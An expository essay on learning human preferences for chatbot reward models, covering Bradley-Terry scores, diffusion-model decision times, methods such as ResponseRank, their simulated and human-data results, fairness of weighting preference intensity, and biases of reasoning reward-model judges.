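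But a theory with more parts is harder to test and to fit to data. If the observer may assume any set of concepts and any way of weighing them, the theory can explain any choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that decisions alone may reveal too little about the concepts people use. They suggest drawing on what language models have learned from text about words such as "helpful" and "honest", which would at least provide evidence beyond the choices.

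They also state much of the case for keeping a single score. A complete list of someone's comparisons would be enormous and give little guidance about new options, whereas a reward function is compact and applies to options nobody has compared. For 100 answers, a table of scores has 100 entries and a table of pairwise preferences has 4,950. A score also usefully smooths out some inconsistency. If an annotator gives their usual answer 85% of the time, a chatbot that always follows the higher score will act on their usual judgement more reliably than they do. A single score is also compatible with treating choice as a process over time, because the diffusion model leads to the same logistic rule when we ignore how long people take.

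This defence works when the score leaves out only noise. It fails when a person's choices form a real cycle, when their mistakes are systematic, or when they can't weigh one consideration against another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept reward learning for narrow tasks where people are willing to make such trade-offs. An annotator judging which of two summaries is clearer is probably willing to make them, but someone deciding whether to emigrate may not be.

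## Does recording how long a choice took improve a learned preference model?

A single choice doesn't show how strong a preference is, and chatbot developers usually ask about each pair of answers only once or a few times. Even with many repetitions, someone who picks the better option 99 times in 100 looks much like someone who always picks it. People usually decide faster when they have a strong preference, so several research groups have added decision times to the data.

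### What a fast choice reveals

Most of these researchers use the simple diffusion model. If v is the drift, b is the threshold and the noise has a variance of 1 per unit of time, the earlier equations for choices and times become

chance of picking the better option = 1 / (1 + e^(−2bv))

mean decision time = (b/v) × tanh(bv)

where tanh(bv) is the probability of choosing the better option minus the probability of choosing the worse one. Without the times, only the first equation remains, which is a Bradley-Terry model with a score difference of 2bv. With a threshold of 1, the two equations give these values:

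| Drift | Chooses the better option | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

Suppose we want to know whether someone's drift is 2 or 4. They would pick the worse option about once in 56 choices with a drift of 2, and once in 3,000 with a drift of 4, so we would learn very little from twenty choices. But their mean decision time would be about half as long with a drift of 4, and twenty decision times would usually be enough to detect that difference.

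Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time*, give the example of an online shop that shows people products they can buy or skip. People skip nearly everything, so their choices barely distinguish a product they almost bought from one they would never consider. To use the times, Li and colleagues divide one equation by the other. Count each choice of the first option as +1 and each choice of the second as −1. Then

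mean choice / mean decision time = v/b

For a drift of 2, the ratio is 0.964/0.482 = 2. If utility is a weighted sum of a product's features, so is this ratio, and ordinary linear regression can estimate the weights from many different pairs of products.

Li and colleagues also worked out how much each question contributes to the estimate. With choices alone and a threshold of 1, the contribution is 1 − tanh²(v), which is 0.42 for a drift of 1, 0.07 for a drift of 2 and 0.001 for a drift of 4. With decision times added, the contribution is at least the shortest mean decision time among the questions asked, so it would be at least about 0.25 even if every question had a drift of 4. For weak preferences, the theory doesn't determine which method is better, and in their experiments adding decision times helped little but did no harm.

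Ayush Sawarni, Sahasrajit Sarmasarkar and Vasilis Syrgkanis extended this approach in 2025 to data in which each question may appear only once, so its times can't be averaged. They first estimate the mean time for each question from similar questions, then fit the rewards so that small errors in the first step barely affect the result. They proved that the error can grow exponentially with the size of the rewards when only choices are used, but only polynomially when times are included. The contributions above follow the same pattern, since 1 − tanh²(v) shrinks exponentially as v grows, while the mean time shrinks roughly as 1/v.

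### A majority that prefers the worse option

A Bradley-Terry model can give the higher score to the option with the lower average utility, as the earlier example of pooled annotators showed. The same happens if 40% of a group have a drift of +3 towards X, the other 60% have a drift of −1, and everyone has a threshold of 1. The average drift is 0.4 × 3 − 0.6 × 1 = +0.6, which favours X. But the first subgroup chooses X 99.8% of the time and the second 11.9% of the time, so X gets only 47% of all choices and the model gives Y the higher score.

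Decision times reveal the minority who strongly prefer X. Among the fastest choices, people choose X about five times as often as Y. From about 0.43 units of time onwards, most choices are for Y.

In *Time Will Tell* (2021), economists Carlos Alós-Ferrer, Ernst Fehr and Nick Netzer proved that response times can reveal a preference without any assumption about the shape of the noise. Let D be the utility difference in favour of X on a given occasion, including noise that averages zero, and suppose that people decide faster the further D is from zero. Then for each time t there is a level s such that X has been chosen by t if D is above s, and Y if D is below −s. If X has been chosen at least as often as Y by every time t, then D is above s at least as often as it is below −s, for every s. Summing the difference between those two probabilities over all s gives the average of D, so that average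 can't be negative, and X is at least as good as Y on average.

Choice frequencies alone can't establish this, because if the noise is skewed, most choices can favor the option with the lower average utility. In the mixed group, X leads early and Y leads at the end, so neither option meets the condition and the theorem can't be used to tell which is preferred. Identifying the preferred option there requires stronger assumptions.

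The ratio used by Li and colleagues doesn't help either if we apply it to the whole group. The mean choice is −0.059 and the mean time is 0.59, so the ratio is −0.10. Because a mean time is always positive, the ratio always has the same sign as the mean choice, which the majority determines. The method was designed for one person, or for people who share the same preferences.

### Recovering the average from one choice each

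Echenique and colleagues solve the problem by giving each choice a weight that depends on its decision time. They count the weight as positive if the person chose X and negative if they chose Y, and then take the average. For this to work, the signed weights of people with any given drift must average exactly that drift. Echenique and colleagues proved that only one smooth weighting function does this for every drift. With a threshold of 1, it gives these weights:

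| Decision time | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 9 | 4 | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0.004 |

In the mixed group, the signed weights average +3 in the first subgroup and −1 in the second, so the overall average is +0.6. We can compute this average without knowing who belongs to which subgroup or asking anyone more than once.

The weights depend on the threshold, which choices alone can't reveal. Someone with a drift of 3 and a threshold of 1 chooses each option exactly as often as someone with a drift of 1 and a threshold of 3, but the person with the higher threshold takes nine times as long on average (2.99 units against 0.33). Echenique and colleagues assume that everyone has the same threshold and estimate it from the fastest choices. Very quick decisions are rare when the threshold is high, because more evidence must accumulate first. How sharply their frequency falls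 at shorter times depends almost entirely on the threshold, whatever the mix of drifts. The estimate converges slowly because it relies on the rarest observations.

### Using only the order of the times

ResponseRank, a method from Kaufmann and colleagues, requires only the much weaker assumption that the same annotator, in similar conditions, tends to decide faster when their preference is stronger.

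Suppose an annotator prefers A to B after 2 seconds and C to D after 6 seconds. Write g for the score difference between A and B, and h for the difference between C and D. Training should make g larger than h, and both larger than 0. ResponseRank applies Luce's rule twice, first to the choice of g from g, h and 0, then to the choice of h from h and 0:

e^g / (e^g + e^h + 1) × e^h / (e^h + 1)

The fitted scores are the ones that maximize this product over all such groups of comparisons. If a group has only one comparison, the product reduces to e^g / (e^g + 1), the usual Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can mix comparisons with and without times. Doubling all of an annotator's times changes nothing, so a slow annotator doesn't appear to have weak preferences.

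### Adapting to a new person

A chatbot could also adjust to someone whose tastes differ from everyone's in its training data. In *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) train a model to predict a person's next choice from a few earlier ones, without retraining for each person. They prove that a simple version of the model can't always do this from choices alone, even with unlimited examples. Adding response times removes this limitation, because the ratio of mean choice to mean response time is proportional to the utility difference between the options.

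The proof covers only a network with one layer that turns a summary of the person's choices into a prediction by a fixed linear rule. The summary is a nonlinear function of the person's preferences, and no linear rule can invert it for everyone. With enough choices, ordinary logistic regression could recover the same preferences when the threshold is fixed, as it is in the paper's model. The result therefore shows a limit of this kind of network, and doesn't show that the choices lack the information.

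### Results with simulated times

Echenique and colleagues simulated up to a million people, each making one choice, with a common threshold of 1.25 and an average drift of 0.25. When individual drifts were spread evenly from −0.25 to 0.75, the average drift estimated from choices alone settled at about 0.22, however many people they added. When they also used response times, the error kept shrinking as they added people. Having to estimate the threshold made the results only moderately worse than when it was known.

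Kaufmann and colleagues simulated data sets of 50 comparisons by five annotators who worked at very different speeds. They generated the response times with a diffusion model and averaged the results over 100 runs.

| Data used | Correct predictions on new pairs |
|---|---|
| Choices only | 76.3% |
| Choices, with times ranked within each annotator | 77.7% |
| Choices, with times ranked across all annotators | 69.9% |
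| Choices, with times shuffled at random | 67.2% |

The gain is small, and using the times carelessly hurts the model much more than using them well helps it. In another simulation with less noisy times, ranking the times within each annotator raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.8%. Across the simulations, ResponseRank matched the choice-only model with 61% to 83% of the data.

Sun and colleagues tested how well GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, predicted simulated people's choices with and without data on how long each choice took. Including the times raised accuracy from 69.4% to 87.5% for new people whose preferences differed from those in training, but lowered it from 92.5% to 90.5% for new people who resembled those in training.

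The researchers programmed all these simulated people to decide faster when they had stronger preferences. The results show that the methods can infer preference strength from decision times that reflect it, but not how much human decision times reveal about it.

### Results with human times

Li and colleagues tested a program that has a fixed amount of a person's time to find that person's favourite option. It chooses which pairs to ask about, drops options that seem poor, and then recommends one. Slow answers leave less time for other questions. In simulations based on three sets of human data, the program recommended the wrong option significantly less often when it used response times as well as choices.

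Sun and colleagues used choices and response times from 42 people in an experiment by Stephanie Smith and Ian Krajbich. Each option was a pair of foods, and participants received one food at random from the pair they chose. Sun's team trained the model on some of the participants, then gave it a few choices from the others.

| Choices shown to the model | Without times | With times |
|---|---|---|
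| 4 | 58.1% | 60.5% |
| 8 | 62.5% | 66.7% |
| 16 | 63.1% | 70.5% |

Echenique and colleagues reanalysed 13,793 choices by 98 people between a smaller sum today and $10 after a delay of up to a year. They tried to recover the average weights people put on money and on waiting from a sample that didn't identify who made each choice. Only the ratio of the two weights was comparable across methods, so they measured error as the angle between the estimated and target weights. With 5,000 choices, including response times reduced this angle from about 6.5 degrees to about 3.6.

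Both methods were already close to the target, which Echenique and colleagues calculated by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to each person's choices and averaging the results. This target isn't an independent measure of what people wanted. Each fitted utility is the person's utility multiplied by their threshold, so a cautious person counts for more in the average. The improvement is evidence that response times contain useful information, but it doesn't show that the method found the average utility.

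In the only test on text, recorded times were not a useful signal of how strong a preference was. Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, a data set of 10,461 pairs of chatbot answers, each judged by four of 227 annotators. Unusually, it records how long every judgement took. They compared times only between judgements by the same annotator of texts of similar length, and repeated the procedure 30 times with different training data. They suspect that the annotation form was partly the cause, because the clock kept running while annotators rated each answer's helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and explained their choices.

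Another measure of preference strength did help on the same data. When Kaufmann and colleagues ranked pairs by how far the four annotators agreed, accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate test of reward models, rose by 3 percentage points. Asking annotators whether their preference was slight or clear raised accuracy by only 0.6 points, which could easily be chance. But measuring agreement requires several people to judge every pair, and it doesn't show how strongly each person prefers an answer, since four people may all slightly prefer the same one.

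The successes with human response times come from short laboratory choices about food and money. Reading two long answers takes far longer than choosing between snacks, so the effect of preference strength on the time may be too small to detect. We can't tell from MultiPref alone whether a simpler form would fix this.

### What else changes a decision time

Reading time is easy to correct for if it adds the same amount to every decision. Li and colleagues assume this amount is known and subtract it, though they report that not knowing it made a negligible difference in their experiments. Echenique and colleagues can estimate it together with the threshold. They suggest adding answer length to the model as another feature if longer answers take longer to compare. But they leave the problem open when reading time varies unpredictably between people and each person makes only one choice.

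The harm from a misleading response time depends on the method and on whether the time is too long or too short. If someone answers the door halfway through a comparison, the method by Echenique and colleagues gives the choice a weight near zero, even though it may have reflected a strong preference. An accidental click after a tenth of a unit of time gets a weight of 9, and it also lowers the estimated threshold, which depends on the fastest choices. ResponseRank is less sensitive to extreme times because it uses only their order, and splitting the comparisons into small groups limits how much one bad time can affect. Meaningless times can still do harm, as the shuffled data showed.

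A deeper problem is that some people are more cautious than others, and so have higher thresholds. Echenique and colleagues prove that if thresholds vary, their basic estimate of the threshold approaches the lowest one in the group. Suppose 40% of people have a drift of +1 and a threshold of 1, and 60% have a drift of −1 and a threshold of 2. The average drift is −0.2, in favour of Y. The method would treat everyone's threshold as 1, so the cautious people's longer times would look like weak preferences. It would estimate their average drift at about −0.14 instead of −1, and the whole group's at about +0.3, in favour of X. Choices alone would give the right answer here, since 64% of them are for Y.

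Using response times can therefore reverse a correct verdict as well as an incorrect one. Echenique and colleagues suggest estimating a separate threshold for each type of task, annotation form or group of annotators, which works if caution varies mainly between those groups. ResponseRank avoids the problem when it compares only times from the same annotator. But a person's threshold may also fall as they deliberate, which is the best policy, according to optimal stopping theory, when they don't know how far apart the options are. The exact weights would then be wrong even if everyone were equally cautious, though the order of the times could still be informative.

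Skill is harder to separate from preference. A programmer may see within seconds that one piece of code fails, while a beginner needs a minute, even if both want working code equally. In the diffusion model, clearer evidence has the same effect as a larger utility difference, because only the drift relative to the noise matters. Ranking times within each annotator removes general differences in speed, but a programmer will still be quicker on questions about code than on those about poetry. Grouping by subject as well would help, but would leave fewer comparisons in each group. None of these methods can separate an expert's confidence from a strong preference.

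### Whose seconds count

The average drift in the mixed group favours X only if one person's +3 is worth three times another person's 1. Echenique and colleagues make this assumption explicitly and present it as a way around Arrow's theorem. Arrow proved that no voting rule based only on people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem doesn't apply if we can also compare how strongly different people feel, which Echenique and colleagues propose to measure by decision times.

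Response times can't establish that a comparison of preference strength between people is fair. The diffusion model sets everyone's noise to the same level and measures utility in units of that noise. Someone whose thoughts about the options are twice as noisy will have half the measured drift, although the outcome may matter just as much to them. Pettigrew faced the same difficulty even within one person, when adding up the utilities of earlier and later selves.

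Even a perfect measure of intensity wouldn't settle whether the group should get X or Y. Sixty per cent prefer Y, and someone who thinks each person should have an equal say could reasonably object if the group got X just because the others feel more strongly. A utilitarian would reply that ignoring intensity lets a majority who barely care override people who care a great deal. Response times make it possible to carry out the utilitarian policy but don't justify it. They could also stop indicating intensity once people knew about the policy, since anyone who wanted more influence could answer faster.

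Comparing response times is easier to defend within one person than between people. If an annotator takes 2 seconds over one pair and 20 over another of the same length, we can probably learn something about both choices from the difference, and ResponseRank uses this information. But a developer who trains one reward model on everyone's answers still has to decide how to weigh the answers of people who disagree.

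Most of this remains hypothetical for language models because the standard preference data sets don't include decision times, as Echenique and colleagues note. Recording them would take almost no extra work. Experience with MultiPref suggests that timing should stop when the annotator chooses, before any further questions. But Sun and colleagues think that times may be hard to measure reliably in practice, so they recommend looking for signals that are easier to collect.

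### Reward models that reason before they judge

Since 2024, developers have also built reward models that write an assessment of the answers before giving a verdict. These models seem to deliberate, and they can take longer over some comparisons than others. They can also be inconsistent, because a model may reach a different verdict if it writes a second assessment.

Some evidence suggests that more reasoning improves accuracy. In 2025, Zijun Liu and colleagues at DeepSeek trained a reward model to write principles for judging answers to a question, use them to criticise each answer, and then score the answers. Combining the scores from several assessments was more accurate than using one. We would expect this whenever the errors are partly random. If each verdict is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of five is right 84% of the time. Errors that all five share,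 such as a bias towards long answers, would remain.

Judges often share a bias toward answers in a particular position. A judge that always picks the first answer is right half the time when the order is random, but it is never right in both orders of the same pair. Chenxi Whitehouse and colleagues (2025) trained a reasoning judge, J1, on both orders of each pair and gave it a consistency reward only when its verdict was correct in both. They reported that J1 outperformed earlier judges of the same size. Because the training targeted the order effect, J1's results don't show that reasoning alone makes verdicts stable.

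Other results suggest that it doesn't. Qian Wang and colleagues (2025) found that reasoning models used as judges were more robust than ordinary language models on questions of fact, but still had a marked bias towards answers in later positions. They were also swayed by phrases that imitate reflection, such as "wait, let me think".

Reasoning can also hide how close a decision was. When a language model scores something, it assigns a probability to each possible score. Victor Wang, Michael Zhang and Eunsol Choi found in 2025 that the average of this distribution is a better guide to quality than the most likely score. When they had the model reason first, the distribution often collapsed onto one score, and accuracy often fell. The spread had contained information about the strength of the judgement, which researchers are trying to recover from people's decision times.

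Andrea de Varda and colleagues (2025) found that, on problems with right answers, such as arithmetic and logic, reasoning models wrote more when the problem took people longer. This gives some support for treating the length of a model's reasoning as its decision time. Preferences are different, because two people can take different lengths of time over the same pair of answers simply because they want different things. Testing whether a judge models human deliberation would require clean decision times for many pairs of answers. One could then check whether the judge writes more about the pairs that people find hard, and changes its verdict on the pairs where people change theirs.

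Developers reward these judges for correct verdicts, not for passing such a test, so the model learns to use extra computation wherever it improves accuracy. J1's training also penalises verdicts that depend on the order of the answers, although people's judgements depend on order too. A judge whose verdicts never depend on order may be more useful than a human annotator, but it represents human judgement less accurately.
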